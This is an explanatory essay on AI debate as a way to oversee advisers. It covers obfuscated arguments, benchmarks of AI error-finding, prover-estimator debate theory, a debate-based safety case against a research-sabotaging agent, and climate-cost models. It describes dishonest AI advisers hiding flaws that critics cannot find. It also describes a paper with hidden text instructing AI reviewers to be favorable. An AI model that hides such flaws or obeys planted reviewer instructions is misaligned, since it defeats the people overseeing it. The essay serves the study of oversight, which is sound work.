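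This fails in at least some subjects. A comment on the same essay describes a system that has learned to translate a language from text in that language alone. The system may detect a wrong translation from the millions of sentences it has seen, yet have no short argument that the translation is wrong. The comment adds that even there a liar might soon run into contradictions.

Finding few obfuscated arguments in existing policy analyses wouldn't show that debating systems will rarely use them, because the people who wrote those analyses weren't trained to win debates. A system rewarded for winning will learn to use whatever arguments its opponents fail to refute, even if no one intends it. Most debate experiments since 2020 have been too small to detect the problem, so we can still only guess how often it would arise.

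### How many errors AI systems find

Measurements of how well AI systems find errors in long documents have improved a lot. On SPOT, a 2025 benchmark made from real errors in published papers, the best model found only about a fifth of the errors, but that result is now mostly of historical interest. Newer tests plant errors in real papers and measure the share a reviewer catches (its recall). Some also count false alarms.

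Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors had three levels of severity. A subtle mathematical error might be a flipped sign on a minor term, and a blatant one might be an equation whose units make no sense. The researchers tested twelve reviewing systems, including their own, Skepthical. Skepthical checks equations with algebra software, recalculates numbers with code, and reads the cited papers.

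| Type of error | Highest recall, astrophysics | Highest recall, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 75.6% | 91.1% |
| General (such as an abstract that contradicts the results) | 82.2% | 84.4% |
| Citations | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| All types, best single system | 70.6% | 81.1% |

Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on clean copies of the papers, and objections to mathematics were the main source of false alarms.

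The systems did best where they could redo the work. Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, reached 91.1% on numerical errors in astrophysics by writing its own checks. Citation errors were the hardest to catch because the reviewer has to open another document. Skepthical, which always opens it, caught 46.7% of them in astrophysics, and no other system exceeded 26.7%. The other systems caught citation errors much more often in machine learning, where the models seem to have already known the literature.

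In Litvak's psychology papers, the best system, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something a careful reader would want. In one paper, he had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Randomly checking the steps on the page can't reveal a missing step, so B has to think of what A left out.

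Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used the same method across eight subject areas, and Litvak reports that their best setup recovered 71.6% of the errors. They too found that models differ in what they catch. They compared the errors caught by Claude Opus 4.7, by GPT-5.5 and in the pooled findings of a group of more efficient models. Only about 32% of the errors caught by at least one of the three were caught by all three.

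Legal citations show that a false step can be hard to find when it resembles a true one. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models noticed when a citation didn't support the claim attached to it. They almost always noticed when the citation was to the wrong case. When it was to the right case but the wrong passage, recall on the hardest examples from court opinions fell to between 36.5% and 60.6%, partly because models often accepted a passage just because it was on the same topic. Better instructions raised both recall and false alarms, and no model combined high recall with few false alarms on the hard examples.

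### From error rates to a debate

These figures suggest that searching isn't always expensive. GPT-5.5 reviewed each psychology paper for about 30 cents, or roughly four cents for each planted error it caught. An opponent that can review a whole paper for 30 cents doesn't need to pick 20 steps at random. Models released since these tests will probably catch more errors.

But a reader who looked in the right place could recognize the planted errors. Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately chose objective errors with a definite location, and their papers had at most 20 pages. The false step in an obfuscated argument looks as plausible as the steps around it, so it is more like the wrong passage from the right case. Recall on ordinary errors therefore overestimates how often B would find that step.

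False alarms also matter more in a debate than in a review. Suppose B recognizes a false step 70% of the time and wrongly objects to 2% of true ones. In an analysis with 399 true steps and one false one, B will raise about eight mistaken objections and have a 30% chance of missing the false step. An author can take a week to sort through such a list, but an official who checks the first three objections and finds that A was right each time may stop listening to B. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors in the ten papers but made 512 comments, and nobody has checked how many of the others were sound.

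Recall on planted errors could also help an honest adviser with a sound analysis persuade the official that the opponent would have found any flaw by now. Suppose the official initially thinks an analysis is equally likely to be sound or fatally flawed, and B, who raises no false alarms, can't point to a flaw. If B finds 71% of fatal flaws, the chance that the analysis has one falls to 22%. If B finds 93% of them, the chance falls to 7%. If B could check only 20 of 400 steps, chosen at random, the chance is still 49%, so the official learns almost nothing from B's failure.

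This calculation fails if A chooses errors with B in mind. A can run the same reviewing tools on its own draft and revise until they flag nothing, leaving only flaws that B is unlikely to catch. Authors have already tried cruder ways of getting past AI reviewers. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* describes a paper containing an instruction for AI reviewers to be favorable, hidden in tiny type that matched the color of a graph. The research sleuth Nick Brown found the instruction in a preprint, and the publisher later retracted the paper.

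### When a result doesn't reproduce

B can redo an analysis instead of reading it for mistakes. Even when people redo published studies, many don't give the same results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, gives success rates of 36% for large replication projects in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. In 2018, researchers requested the data and code behind 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%.

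AI agents now do some of this work. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) reports that agents rebuilt a large share of published social-science results from the papers' text and data, without seeing the original code. According to the survey, an agent that tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 computational physics papers raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. Litvak mentions that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have agreed to add assessments from Refine.ink, a commercial tool, to their submission process. In his test, Refine.ink caught 57 of the 100 errors, including some that the general-purpose models missed.

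B can locate an error by reproducing A's analysis if B has intermediate results to compare. When their totals differ, B can compare subtotals to find where the difference arises. If A publishes only the total, B knows after a failed reproduction that something is wrong, but not what. A may not even have made a mistake. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, some results differed because the original paper hadn't fully described its method and the agent had to guess at an assumption.

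Agents are also weaker on the parts of an analysis that call for judgment. The survey describes agents that reliably caught technical problems in student projects but missed problems of interpretation and context. Redoing the arithmetic of a cost estimate won't reveal that the analyst chose the wrong comparison group.

### A sign error found in a day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements.

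This error was easier to find than the arithmetic of random checks would suggest for a mathematical proof, which is about as conjunctive as an argument can be. A reader can check every line of a proof, and anyone who redoes the line with the wrong sign can see the mistake without outside facts or judgment about what is reasonable. Two other manuscripts also depended on the faulty construction, which gave the error more places to cause visible trouble.

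Nobody was defending the mistake, which also mattered. The model hadn't picked the error for being hard to spot, and OpenAI had good reason to withdraw the papers quickly. A dishonest adviser would have argued that the sign was right, or that it made no difference to the result.

The speed is also a little misleading. The file name of one of the withdrawn manuscripts includes the date September 18, so the error may have gone unnoticed inside the company for almost three weeks. Three withdrawals from 722 manuscripts also can't show how many errors remain. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he wasn't surprised that one error had led to three withdrawals, and that he suspected people would find more.

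The 20-year filter life in A's boiler analysis is a different sort of error, because B can find it only by doubting that figure and looking up how long the filter lasts. Redoing A's calculation wouldn't expose the error, since the calculation is correct.

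## Who should lose when nobody can point to the flaw

Suppose adviser B challenges the number of boilers, the price of the filters and the running costs, and the official finds that A was right each time. When time runs out, B still says that the analysis must be wrong somewhere, and the official has to rule for one of them. The burden of proof determines which side loses when the judge can't settle the matter. The debate rules researchers have proposed since 2020 differ mainly in which side bears it.

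One adviser, the advocate, puts forward the analysis, and another, the critic, attacks it. So far the advocate has been the dishonest one. But a dishonest critic may also attack a sound analysis, and a good rule has to handle both cases.

### Three rules

An official could choose among these rules:

- The critic loses unless it can point to a false step.
- The advocate must write out every step in a form that the official could check. The critic then loses unless it can point to a false one.
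- The advocate loses if serious doubt remains, even when nobody can say which step is false.

Researchers judge rules for deciding who loses by two properties. A rule is complete if true conclusions can win, and sound if false ones don't. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines both in terms of probabilities. A rule has completeness c if an honest advocate with a true conclusion wins with probability at least c, whatever the critic does. It has soundness s if an honest critic can limit any advocate of a false conclusion to a probability of winning of at most s. In the paper, c must be above one half and s below it.

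Neither property is worth much alone, since a judge can get either one by always ruling for the same side.

| The analysis | Critic must point to a flaw | Advocate writes out every step | Advocate must remove the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and would survive a few errors | Wins | Wins if short enough to write out | Wins |
| True, but any one error would sink it | Wins | Wins if short enough to write out | Loses |
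| False, with a flaw the critic can find | Loses | Loses | Loses |
| False and obfuscated | Wins | Loses | Loses |

If the critic must find the flaw, the rule is complete but not sound, because a dishonest advocate can win with an obfuscated argument. If the advocate must remove all doubt, the rule is sound, but true conclusions that rest on delicate arguments also lose. Requiring the full argument in writing gives both completeness and soundness, but only when someone can write it out.

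### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the written-argument rule doubly-efficient debate, because it limits the debaters' work as well as the judge's. The review of caffeine studies, in which B repeats A's instructions and compares results, follows this rule. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the rule never gives a wrong result (c = 1 and s = 0).

The rule is useful when drafting laws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so a single wrong character can make a legal text fail. Nobody wants to pay lawyers to read every line that an AI system drafts. Under this rule, an opposing system reads every line, and a person reads only the passage it objects to.

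Another version of the debate handles judgments on which people disagree. For each judgment, the advocate predicts what share of people would say yes. It might leave a study out of the caffeine review and predict that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in the study's method. If the critic objects, the judge puts the question to a sample of people and checks whether the share is close to three quarters. The guarantees fall to c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, but holding 101 independent debates and going with the majority gives the right answer about 98% of the time.

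This version works well only if small shifts in individual judgments don't move the conclusion too much. A number K measures this sensitivity. If no judgment's probability shifts by more than one percentage point, the conclusion's probability shifts by less than K points. When every step matters, K can be as large as the number of steps. The judge's work grows with K², so the saving disappears once K reaches about the square root of the number of steps, which is 20 for a 400-step analysis.

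A fixed number of judgments can also be large. Even with K = 1, the published method has the judge collect about 20 million opinions on the disputed step. That figure comes from a proof that was not designed to minimize it, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer.

The main drawback of this rule is that it makes arguments longer. The 400 instinctive steps described earlier became 160,000 once each had a justification that a person could judge. AI advisers read and write quickly, so 160,000 steps may be manageable, but another such layer would make 64 million. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a worse case, in which a system answers quickly from rules of thumb it learned in training. A full justification would be about as long as all its training data, so an honest adviser in that position would know the answer but couldn't file the argument for it.

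### Probabilities instead of accusations

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to avoid writing everything out without letting obfuscated arguments win. The advocate, Alice, is the prover. The critic, Bob, is the estimator, who never has to say where the flaw is. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice then has to show that he is wrong. The version of July 2026 works like this:

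1. Alice says whether the conclusion is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few smaller claims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the smaller claims, which also fixes a probability for each claim by itself.
4. If Bob's new probabilities imply a different figure for the larger claim from the one he gave before, Alice gains if she named the right direction and loses if she named the wrong one.
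5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, ideally the one where Bob is furthest from the truth, and they return to step 2 with that claim.
6. When a claim is small enough to check, the judge says whether it is true. Alice wins or loses points according to how far off Bob's probability was and whether she named the right direction.

Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which on average is larger when Bob's first probability agrees more closely with her answer. The stakes then rise by a fixed factor each round, so an error exposed late outweighs anything Bob gained earlier by lying.

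Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten steps. Exactly one step is false, and neither Alice nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Bob thinks that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be it, so he can consistently give each step a 90% chance of being true and the conclusion a 0% chance. Alice must then bet against one of his 90% figures. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points once in ten, which averages to zero. Saying it is too high also averages to zero.

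This differs from the earlier rules, under which Bob had to guess which of the ten steps to attack and usually lost. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare his task to reviewing a colleague's software. A reviewer often can't find the bug but can tell roughly where bugs are likely and ask for tests that would show whether the program works.

### The honest advocate's problem

Now suppose that all ten steps are true and Bob is the liar. He can give the same figures, 0% for the conclusion and 90% for each step. Alice knows that every step is true, so she says that one of the 90% figures is too low and is certain to gain 0.1 points. But Bob's figure for the conclusion was off by 100 percentage points, while any step figure she challenges is off by only 10.

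Another layer makes this worse. If each step rests on ten smaller ones, there are 100 leaves, and Bob can assign each a 99% probability. He then gives Alice only 1/100 of a point when the judge checks a leaf. If the stakes rise by a factor of four each round, she would have received 1/64 of a point from an honest Bob, so Bob loses less by lying.

The rules therefore need the advocate's argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its steps can't much change the conclusion. The definition uses a number ρ (the Greek letter rho):

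- Allow any pattern of errors in the smaller claims, as long as no single claim is wrong with probability greater than ε.
- The split is ρ-stable if the larger claim then comes out wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, for every value of ε.
- The whole argument is ρ-stable if this holds at every split that the debate might reach.

The early version of the paper got this definition wrong. It used conditional probabilities, which describe how likely one claim is to be wrong given the answers to others. The July 2026 version uses each claim's own probability and allows the errors to occur together in any pattern. This condition is harder to meet, because a dishonest critic can arrange the supposed errors in whatever way does the most damage.

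### Two thirds of the studies

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a majority vote of scientific studies as an example of a stable argument. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the official will accept that it works if a majority of the studies say so. At least ten of the 40 must be wrong to overturn the majority, because that leaves only 30 of 60.

If each of the 40 has a probability ε of being wrong, then on average 40ε of them are wrong. Overturning the majority takes ten wrong at once, so the probability of that is at most 40ε/10, or 4ε. The stability constant ρ is therefore 4. It can't be lower, because if ten of the 40 are chosen at random to be wrong, each has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, but the majority is always overturned.

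For a conjunctive argument with q steps, the constant is q. Suppose exactly one step is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Each step is then wrong with probability 1/q, but the conclusion is certainly wrong.

The same kind of argument can be stable or fragile depending on its margin:

| Studies in favor, out of 60 | Errors needed to overturn the majority | Stability constant ρ |
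|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 2 |
| 45 | 15 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 4 |
| 35 | 5 | 7 |
| 31 | 1 | 31 |

A result decided by a majority of 31 inputs is almost as sensitive to changes in them as a result that depends on a chain of 31 steps. An official can't tell from an analysis's form alone whether it is stable. Finding out how much the results of real economic models change when their inputs change requires examining those models.

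### What the theorem guarantees

For an argument that splits d times before it reaches the leaves, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on Alice's average earnings:

- Completeness: if Alice is honest, knows the answer to every claim in her argument and has a ρ-stable argument, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: for every Alice there is a Bob who holds her earnings to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here p is the share of questions that she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computing.

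An Alice who is right about 90% of questions therefore earns at most 90% of what an honest Alice with stable arguments can earn, plus the margin. The soundness bound holds whether or not arguments are stable, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by making hers unstable. An honest Alice needs only one stable argument for each conclusion, and training should teach her to use it.

These bounds are weaker than they may sound to an official. They hold on average over many questions, which suits training but doesn't guarantee the right verdict in a single debate about one rule. The completeness bound also assumes that Alice knows every answer in her argument, so it doesn't cover an honest adviser who is sure of her conclusion but unsure about one figure behind it.

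The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure for constructing him requires the true answers, so nobody can run it and training would have to find him some other way. Bob must also keep a probability for every combination of answers, and 60 studies have more than a billion billion combinations. Although the 60-study example is stable, it is far too wide for Bob to handle in one split.

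### Nine levels of halving

Under these rules, a purely conjunctive argument takes more work to defend than to read. Splitting a 400-step analysis in half until single steps remain takes about nine levels (d = 9), since 2⁹ = 512. Both halves must be right at every level, so q = 2 and ρ = 2. If the last round is worth one point, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/2¹⁰ of a point, or 1/1,024. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that it takes about ρ^d debates, here 512, before the difference between honesty and dishonesty starts to show. An official who can check 512 single steps could read all 400 steps of the analysis instead.

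Each of those debates may also require Bob to consult a copy of Alice many times. The number of consultations grows as q × 2^(3q) × n × d³/η², where n is the length of the question. The margin η must be smaller than 1/1,024, or it outweighs the reward for honesty. With q = 2, d = 9 and η just under that limit, the formula gives about 98 billion times n, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. This is an upper bound from a proof, and a real critic might need far fewer consultations.

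*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October 2026 by a group that includes four of the same researchers, proves that any debate rule needs at least roughly ρ^d checks if the critic and judge learn about steps only by checking them. For a conjunctive argument with 512 leaves, the critic and judge together need at least 461 checks to be right 95% of the time, though the critic may do nearly all of them. Knowledge of the subject might reduce this number. The proof treats human judgment as a black box that the critic can only query, whereas an adviser who knows a lot about boilers may have good reasons to check the filters first.

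The same work proposes a simpler rule for Bob. After Alice splits a claim and answers the parts, Bob can show that her answers depend too much on a few parts, in which case she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one part at random, with odds he works out from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part. He doesn't need to know whether any of her answers is right. If she is lying, each run exposes her with probability at least 1/ρ^d, and this bound holds for every question, not just on average.

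A stable argument takes few runs to check this way. Suppose each of the 60 studies rests on 60 pieces of evidence, and a two-thirds majority again decides. That makes 3,600 pieces of evidence, but each run has at least a 1 in 16 chance (1/4 × 1/4) of exposing a lie, so 47 runs give a 95% chance of catching it. If Alice claimed only that 31 of the 60 studies were favorable, Bob could object that one error would overturn her case.

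Under this rule, an honest adviser B can challenge the boiler analysis even without knowing which figure is wrong. B can often show that an error in any one of several figures would turn the benefit into a loss, and the official can check that with a calculator. But an honest advocate whose case really is that sensitive to error also loses.

### Whether a critic is needed at all

Stable arguments are so easy to check that the judge may not need a second AI system. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) are wary of debate because it assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They show how a judge can instead spot-check a single advocate's work, provided that the result stays the same when a small share of the human judgments in it are wrong. If the result survives errors in a tenth of the judgments, the judge needs a modest multiple of ten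 checks, however long the analysis is. The method of calculation has to be fixed in advance, as when an agency must follow a published formula.

Chen and colleagues' method fails on the same arguments as debate does, those in which every answer matters and the judge therefore has to check them all. They suggest making such an analysis more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority view.

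Using several sources for each step protects against honest mistakes. Suppose an analysis has 30 steps and each source is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. With one source for each step, the chance that all 30 steps are right is 4%. Taking the majority of three sources for each step raises it to 43%, and taking the majority of five raises it to 77%.

Extra sources do much less against a dishonest advocate, who can put two false sources behind the same step. With three sources for each of 30 steps, two false sources out of 90 are enough to invalidate the analysis. Checking one source at random has a 1 in 45 chance of finding a false one, compared with 1 in 30 if each step had a single source and one was false. The extra sources make lying harder only if the advocate can't easily find or invent two false ones that agree.

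### The original examples

Beth Barnes praised the formal work when the prover-estimator rules appeared in 2025, but she didn't think the rules solved the examples that had raised the problem. The honest physics arguments that she and Christiano wrote out in 2020 were long and fairly conjunctive, and the stability condition excludes such arguments. She had always seen the hard part as completeness, which means getting the judge to accept honest arguments, because a judge can avoid being fooled just by refusing to trust any argument that might be obfuscated.

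The protocol's designers had already said they hadn't settled whether most questions have stable arguments. The reply to Barnes was that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments would still learn something important, namely that such arguments threaten only completeness. A critic with about as much computing power as the advocate can stop a liar from benefiting, which the older rules couldn't guarantee. The July 2026 version of the paper keeps the title *Avoiding Obfuscation*, but its abstract says only that the new rules "mitigate" the problem.

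Barnes has the stronger argument on policy questions. An official who wants only to avoid being fooled can already ignore both advisers. The floor proved in October also supports her, because it means no better rule of the same general kind will rescue conjunctive arguments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the important questions fall into two groups. Some, like mathematical proofs, depend on every step, and a computer can check those. Others rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, and debate can handle them. The boiler analysis fits neither group well. A spreadsheet can confirm all its multiplications, but the whole result depends on one uncertain figure, the filter's life.

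### Training small models under the rules

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first full attempt to train language models by prover-estimator debate. Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Two much stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the judge.

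Training ran for up to 100 rounds. Each round updated the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's answers, and every fifth round also updated the prover using the rewards it had earned. Neither improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover also barely changed from its starting model.

Larger versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. In one debate after training, the three-billion-parameter prover split a claim into parts that were barely related to it. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it was given the passage.

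Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives don't guarantee that ordinary training will find the honest strategy, and that model size alone doesn't explain the failure. Their evidence can't establish the point about size, because all the models were small. They list limited scale and computing power among the likely reasons for the lack of learning. They also trained the estimator for accuracy instead of the rewards that the theorem uses.

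The experiment didn't test obfuscation either. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow to save computing and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The models failed to become good critics even though nobody was trying to deceive them. This is still a useful warning about the soundness proof, which shows that a good critic exists but not how to train one.

### A safety case with no evidence for stability

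*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines what it would take to rely on debate in practice. It sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. Debate is supposed to train the agent to be honest.

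Buhl and colleagues' sketch assumes a debate rule that defeats obfuscated arguments, and they had prover-estimator debate in mind. The sketch also needs evidence that the questions the agent will face have stable answers. They weren't sure how to support that claim, so they left the space for the evidence blank. They point out that unstable questions wouldn't make the system unsafe, because it would return no answer to them. But the system would be of little use if that happened often.

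The argument applies only to low-stakes settings, where a few wrong answers can't do great harm. Training by debate can at best keep the average error rate low, and continued training corrects mistakes as they appear. The argument also excludes questions that involve value judgments. A decision about a national emissions rule falls outside both limits, since one error can cost billions and the official has to weigh health against money.

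For the agent's final research papers, where more is at stake, Buhl and colleagues would hold several debates and use a paper only if it passed every one. If a true analysis passes each debate 90% of the time and a false one 20%, requiring five passes would accept only about 0.03% of false analyses, but it would also reject 41% of true ones. This calculation assumes that errors are independent across debates, but a critic that loses to an obfuscated argument once may well lose to it every time.

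### When doing nothing is also a decision

If the debate ends without an answer, the boilers stay unregulated. If A is right, each year without the rule costs the country $400 million in lost net benefits. If B is right, each year with it costs $50 million. The official should therefore issue the rule if there is more than an 11% chance that A is right, since 11% of $400 million is about 89% of $50 million. Ruling against A because some doubt remains would be a serious mistake. If a bad rule would instead cost $2 billion a year, the official would need to be 83% sure that A is right.

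The burden of proof should therefore depend on what each kind of error would cost. But A supplies one of the figures, and could lower the bar from 11% to 1% by claiming net benefits of $4,950 million instead of $400 million. The official should set the bar using only estimates of the stakes that both advisers accept or that were made by someone else.

If the critic has to find the flaw, whoever submits the long analysis has the advantage, whether they support regulation or oppose it. An adviser to boiler owners could submit an obfuscated analysis claiming that a proposed regulation would close hundreds of plants, and an honest opponent would be just as unable to find the flaw. An official who puts this burden on critics should at least ask both sides for a full analysis, so that each has to defend its own and criticize the other's.

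Requiring every step in writing treats the two sides more evenly, and it suits analyses made mostly of arithmetic and sourced figures. The official has to set this requirement early so that the critic has time to read everything before the meeting. Some good advice will miss the deadline or be impossible to put in writing, and leaving it out favors the side whose evidence is easiest to write down.

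If the advocate must remove the doubt, the existing policy usually stays in place. A dishonest critic who wants no rule can succeed just by showing that the case for one is delicate, even if that case is correct. The official can reduce this bias by holding two debates, one in which A defends the claim that the boiler rule brings net benefits and one in which B defends the claim that it doesn't. The theory permits this because the prover may argue for either answer.

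If only one of the two cases survives, the official has a reason to act on it. If both fail, more argument about the steps is unlikely to help, and evidence about the total would be more useful. The agency could ask plants that already use the filters what they spend on them over several years, which would test A's conclusion without anyone having to find the false step.

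## Economic models

Adviser A's boiler analysis depends on a few figures, but an economic model can have thousands. An analysis's exposure is how easily it can contain a flaw that an honest opponent can't find.

### Six questions about exposure

Six questions give a rough idea of how exposed an analysis is:

- How many steps must all hold? One false figure can sink a conjunctive argument.
- Is the supporting evidence independent? Several estimates can agree because they share a mistake.
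- Do small changes in the inputs flip the conclusion? If they do, the analysis isn't stable, and B may have to find a very small error.
- Can an outsider check a step? An official can look up how long a filter lasts, but not what a carbon tax will do to wages in 2060.
- Can the opponent get the data and code? Without them, B may find that a total is wrong but not why.
- Will outcomes reveal an error? An adviser has less reason to risk a false forecast if everyone will see the result next year.

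One good answer can make up for several bad ones, so the answers can't simply be added into a score. A model with ten thousand steps isn't very exposed to obfuscation if B can rerun them all overnight and compare results, but a one-page estimate that depends on a survey only A has seen is highly exposed.

### The price of a ton of carbon dioxide

The social cost of carbon is an estimate of the harm, in dollars, from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. Multiplying it by the number of tons a rule would prevent gives the rule's climate benefit. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) calculates it in four stages:

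1. Researchers project the world's population, income and emissions as far as the year 2300.
2. A climate model converts the emissions into temperatures, with and without some extra carbon dioxide.
3. A damage model puts a dollar value on the difference, for example through lost crops and worse health.
4. Discounting converts the harm in each future year into a value for the year of the emission.

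Discounting shrinks distant harms. At a steady 1.5% a year, $1,000 of harm a century from now counts as $226 today, and at 2.5% it counts as $85. The EPA's rates vary over time with economic growth, but they start near 1.5%, 2.0% or 2.5%. The agency also used three damage models, one that works region by region, one that works country by country and one that summarizes earlier studies. For a ton emitted in 2020, it got these results in 2020 dollars:

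| Starting discount rate | Regional model | Country model | Summary of studies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $110 | $120 | $120 | $120 |
| 2.0% | $190 | $190 | $200 | $190 |
| 1.5% | $330 | $310 | $370 | $340 |

Lowering the discount rate by one percentage point nearly triples the estimated damage per ton of emissions, while changing the damage model at a fixed rate moves the estimate by about a fifth at most. Suppose a rule would prevent 10 million tons of emissions a year at an annual cost of $1.5 billion. At the highest discount rate, the rule's costs exceed its benefits by $300 million a year. Its benefits exceed its costs by $400 million a year at the middle rate and $1.9 billion at the lowest.

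Measurement alone can't settle the discount rate. The usual formula starts with a rate for how much less people care about a harm just because it comes later, then adds the growth rate of incomes multiplied by a number for how quickly an extra dollar matters less as people get richer. The EPA cites a survey that asked economists for the first rate and the multiplier. The most common answers were zero and 1, and the averages were 1.1% and 1.35. If incomes grow by 1.5% a year, the most common answers give a discount rate of 1.5%, and the averages give 3.1%. The EPA took its own rates from market interest rates but acknowledges that the choice is partly ethical.

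The estimate is therefore unstable, but the argument for it isn't obfuscated, because B can name the discount rate in one sentence and show the official the three rows of the table. A dishonest adviser would do better to put an error somewhere that gets less attention.

| Question | Answer for the social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| Must many steps all hold? | The four stages form a chain, though separate harms within the damage stage add up, so an error in one of them does less |
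| Is the evidence independent? | Partly. The three damage models use the same population, climate and discounting stages |
| Do small changes flip the conclusion? | Yes, for any rule whose cost per ton lies between about $120 and $340 |
| Can an outsider check a step? | The arithmetic, yes. The damage from warming that nobody has experienced, no |
| Can the opponent get data and code? | Yes. A public repository, *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, has instructions for replicating the estimates |
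| Will outcomes reveal an error? | No. The projections run to 2300, and nobody can observe the world without the extra ton |

Averaging the damage models gives some protection against an error in any one of them. If an error doubled the country model's figure at the 2.0% rate, the average would rise by only a third, from $193 to $257. But an error in the climate stage would affect all three models.

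The EPA notes that the models partly measure different kinds of damage, so their similar totals don't confirm the estimates for each kind. The calculation also omits many harms, including most of those from changes in rainfall, and so treats them as zero. The agency thinks its figures are probably too low for that reason.

### Are such models worth using?

In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, MIT economist Robert Pindyck (2015) calls integrated assessment models, which combine climate science and economics, close to useless for analyzing policy. He argues that modelers have so much freedom in choosing equations and inputs that they can get "almost any result one desires", and that a complicated model then makes an opinion look like science.

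Pindyck's main example is the damage function in DICE, a well-known climate model by the economist William Nordhaus. It multiplies economic output by 1/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²), where T is the warming in degrees Celsius and the modeler chooses π₁ and π₂. Pindyck points out that no theory or data supports T² over T³. If a modeler sets π₁ to zero and chooses π₂ so that each version gives a 2% loss of output at 2°C, then at 5°C the T² version gives an 11% loss and the T³ version gives a 24% loss.

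Many modelers handle uncertainty by running a model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs, as the EPA did. Pindyck thinks this achieves nothing here, because the modeler also has to invent the probabilities for the draws. He prefers expert opinion, perhaps with some simple models that anyone can follow.

*The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy* (Metcalf and Stock, 2015) defends the models. Metcalf and Stock argue that agencies need a number and that declining to adopt one amounts to adopting zero, which is clearly wrong. They see the official figure as the current output of a process that should include outside review and regular updates. They also argue that others should be able to replicate the calculation and that non-experts should be able to understand roughly how it works. They think a panel of experts who name a figure without using a model would do worse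 by these standards.

Metcalf and Stock have the better argument about exposure. If a panel announces a figure of $190, B has no steps to examine and can only question the panel's judgment. If A uses DICE, B can show the official how the result changes when T³ replaces T² in the damage function. Pindyck was also criticizing the damage functions in older models, and the EPA's draw on much more data. But his criticism still holds for very high temperatures, because studies of past weather cover only small changes over short periods.

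*Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) later told US agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions, with few if any exceptions, because the uncertainties, including the discount rate, were "too great". Clark was the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations. In the terms of debate, he made the advocate lose if serious doubt remained. He set aside all nine of the EPA's estimates, which run from $110 to $370, because of doubt about which one is right.

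### Same data, different answers

Honest analysts often disagree even when they have the same data. In one study, 29 teams examined whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't. In another, 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses about stock markets, and the spread among their estimates was about as large as the statistical uncertainty in a single team's estimate.

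A third study is more worrying for debate. Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, and the teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect. The organizers recorded every choice they could identify in each team's work, but these choices left more than 95% of the variation in the results unexplained. An adviser asked why two of those teams disagreed would often have had no answer, even with access to both analyses.

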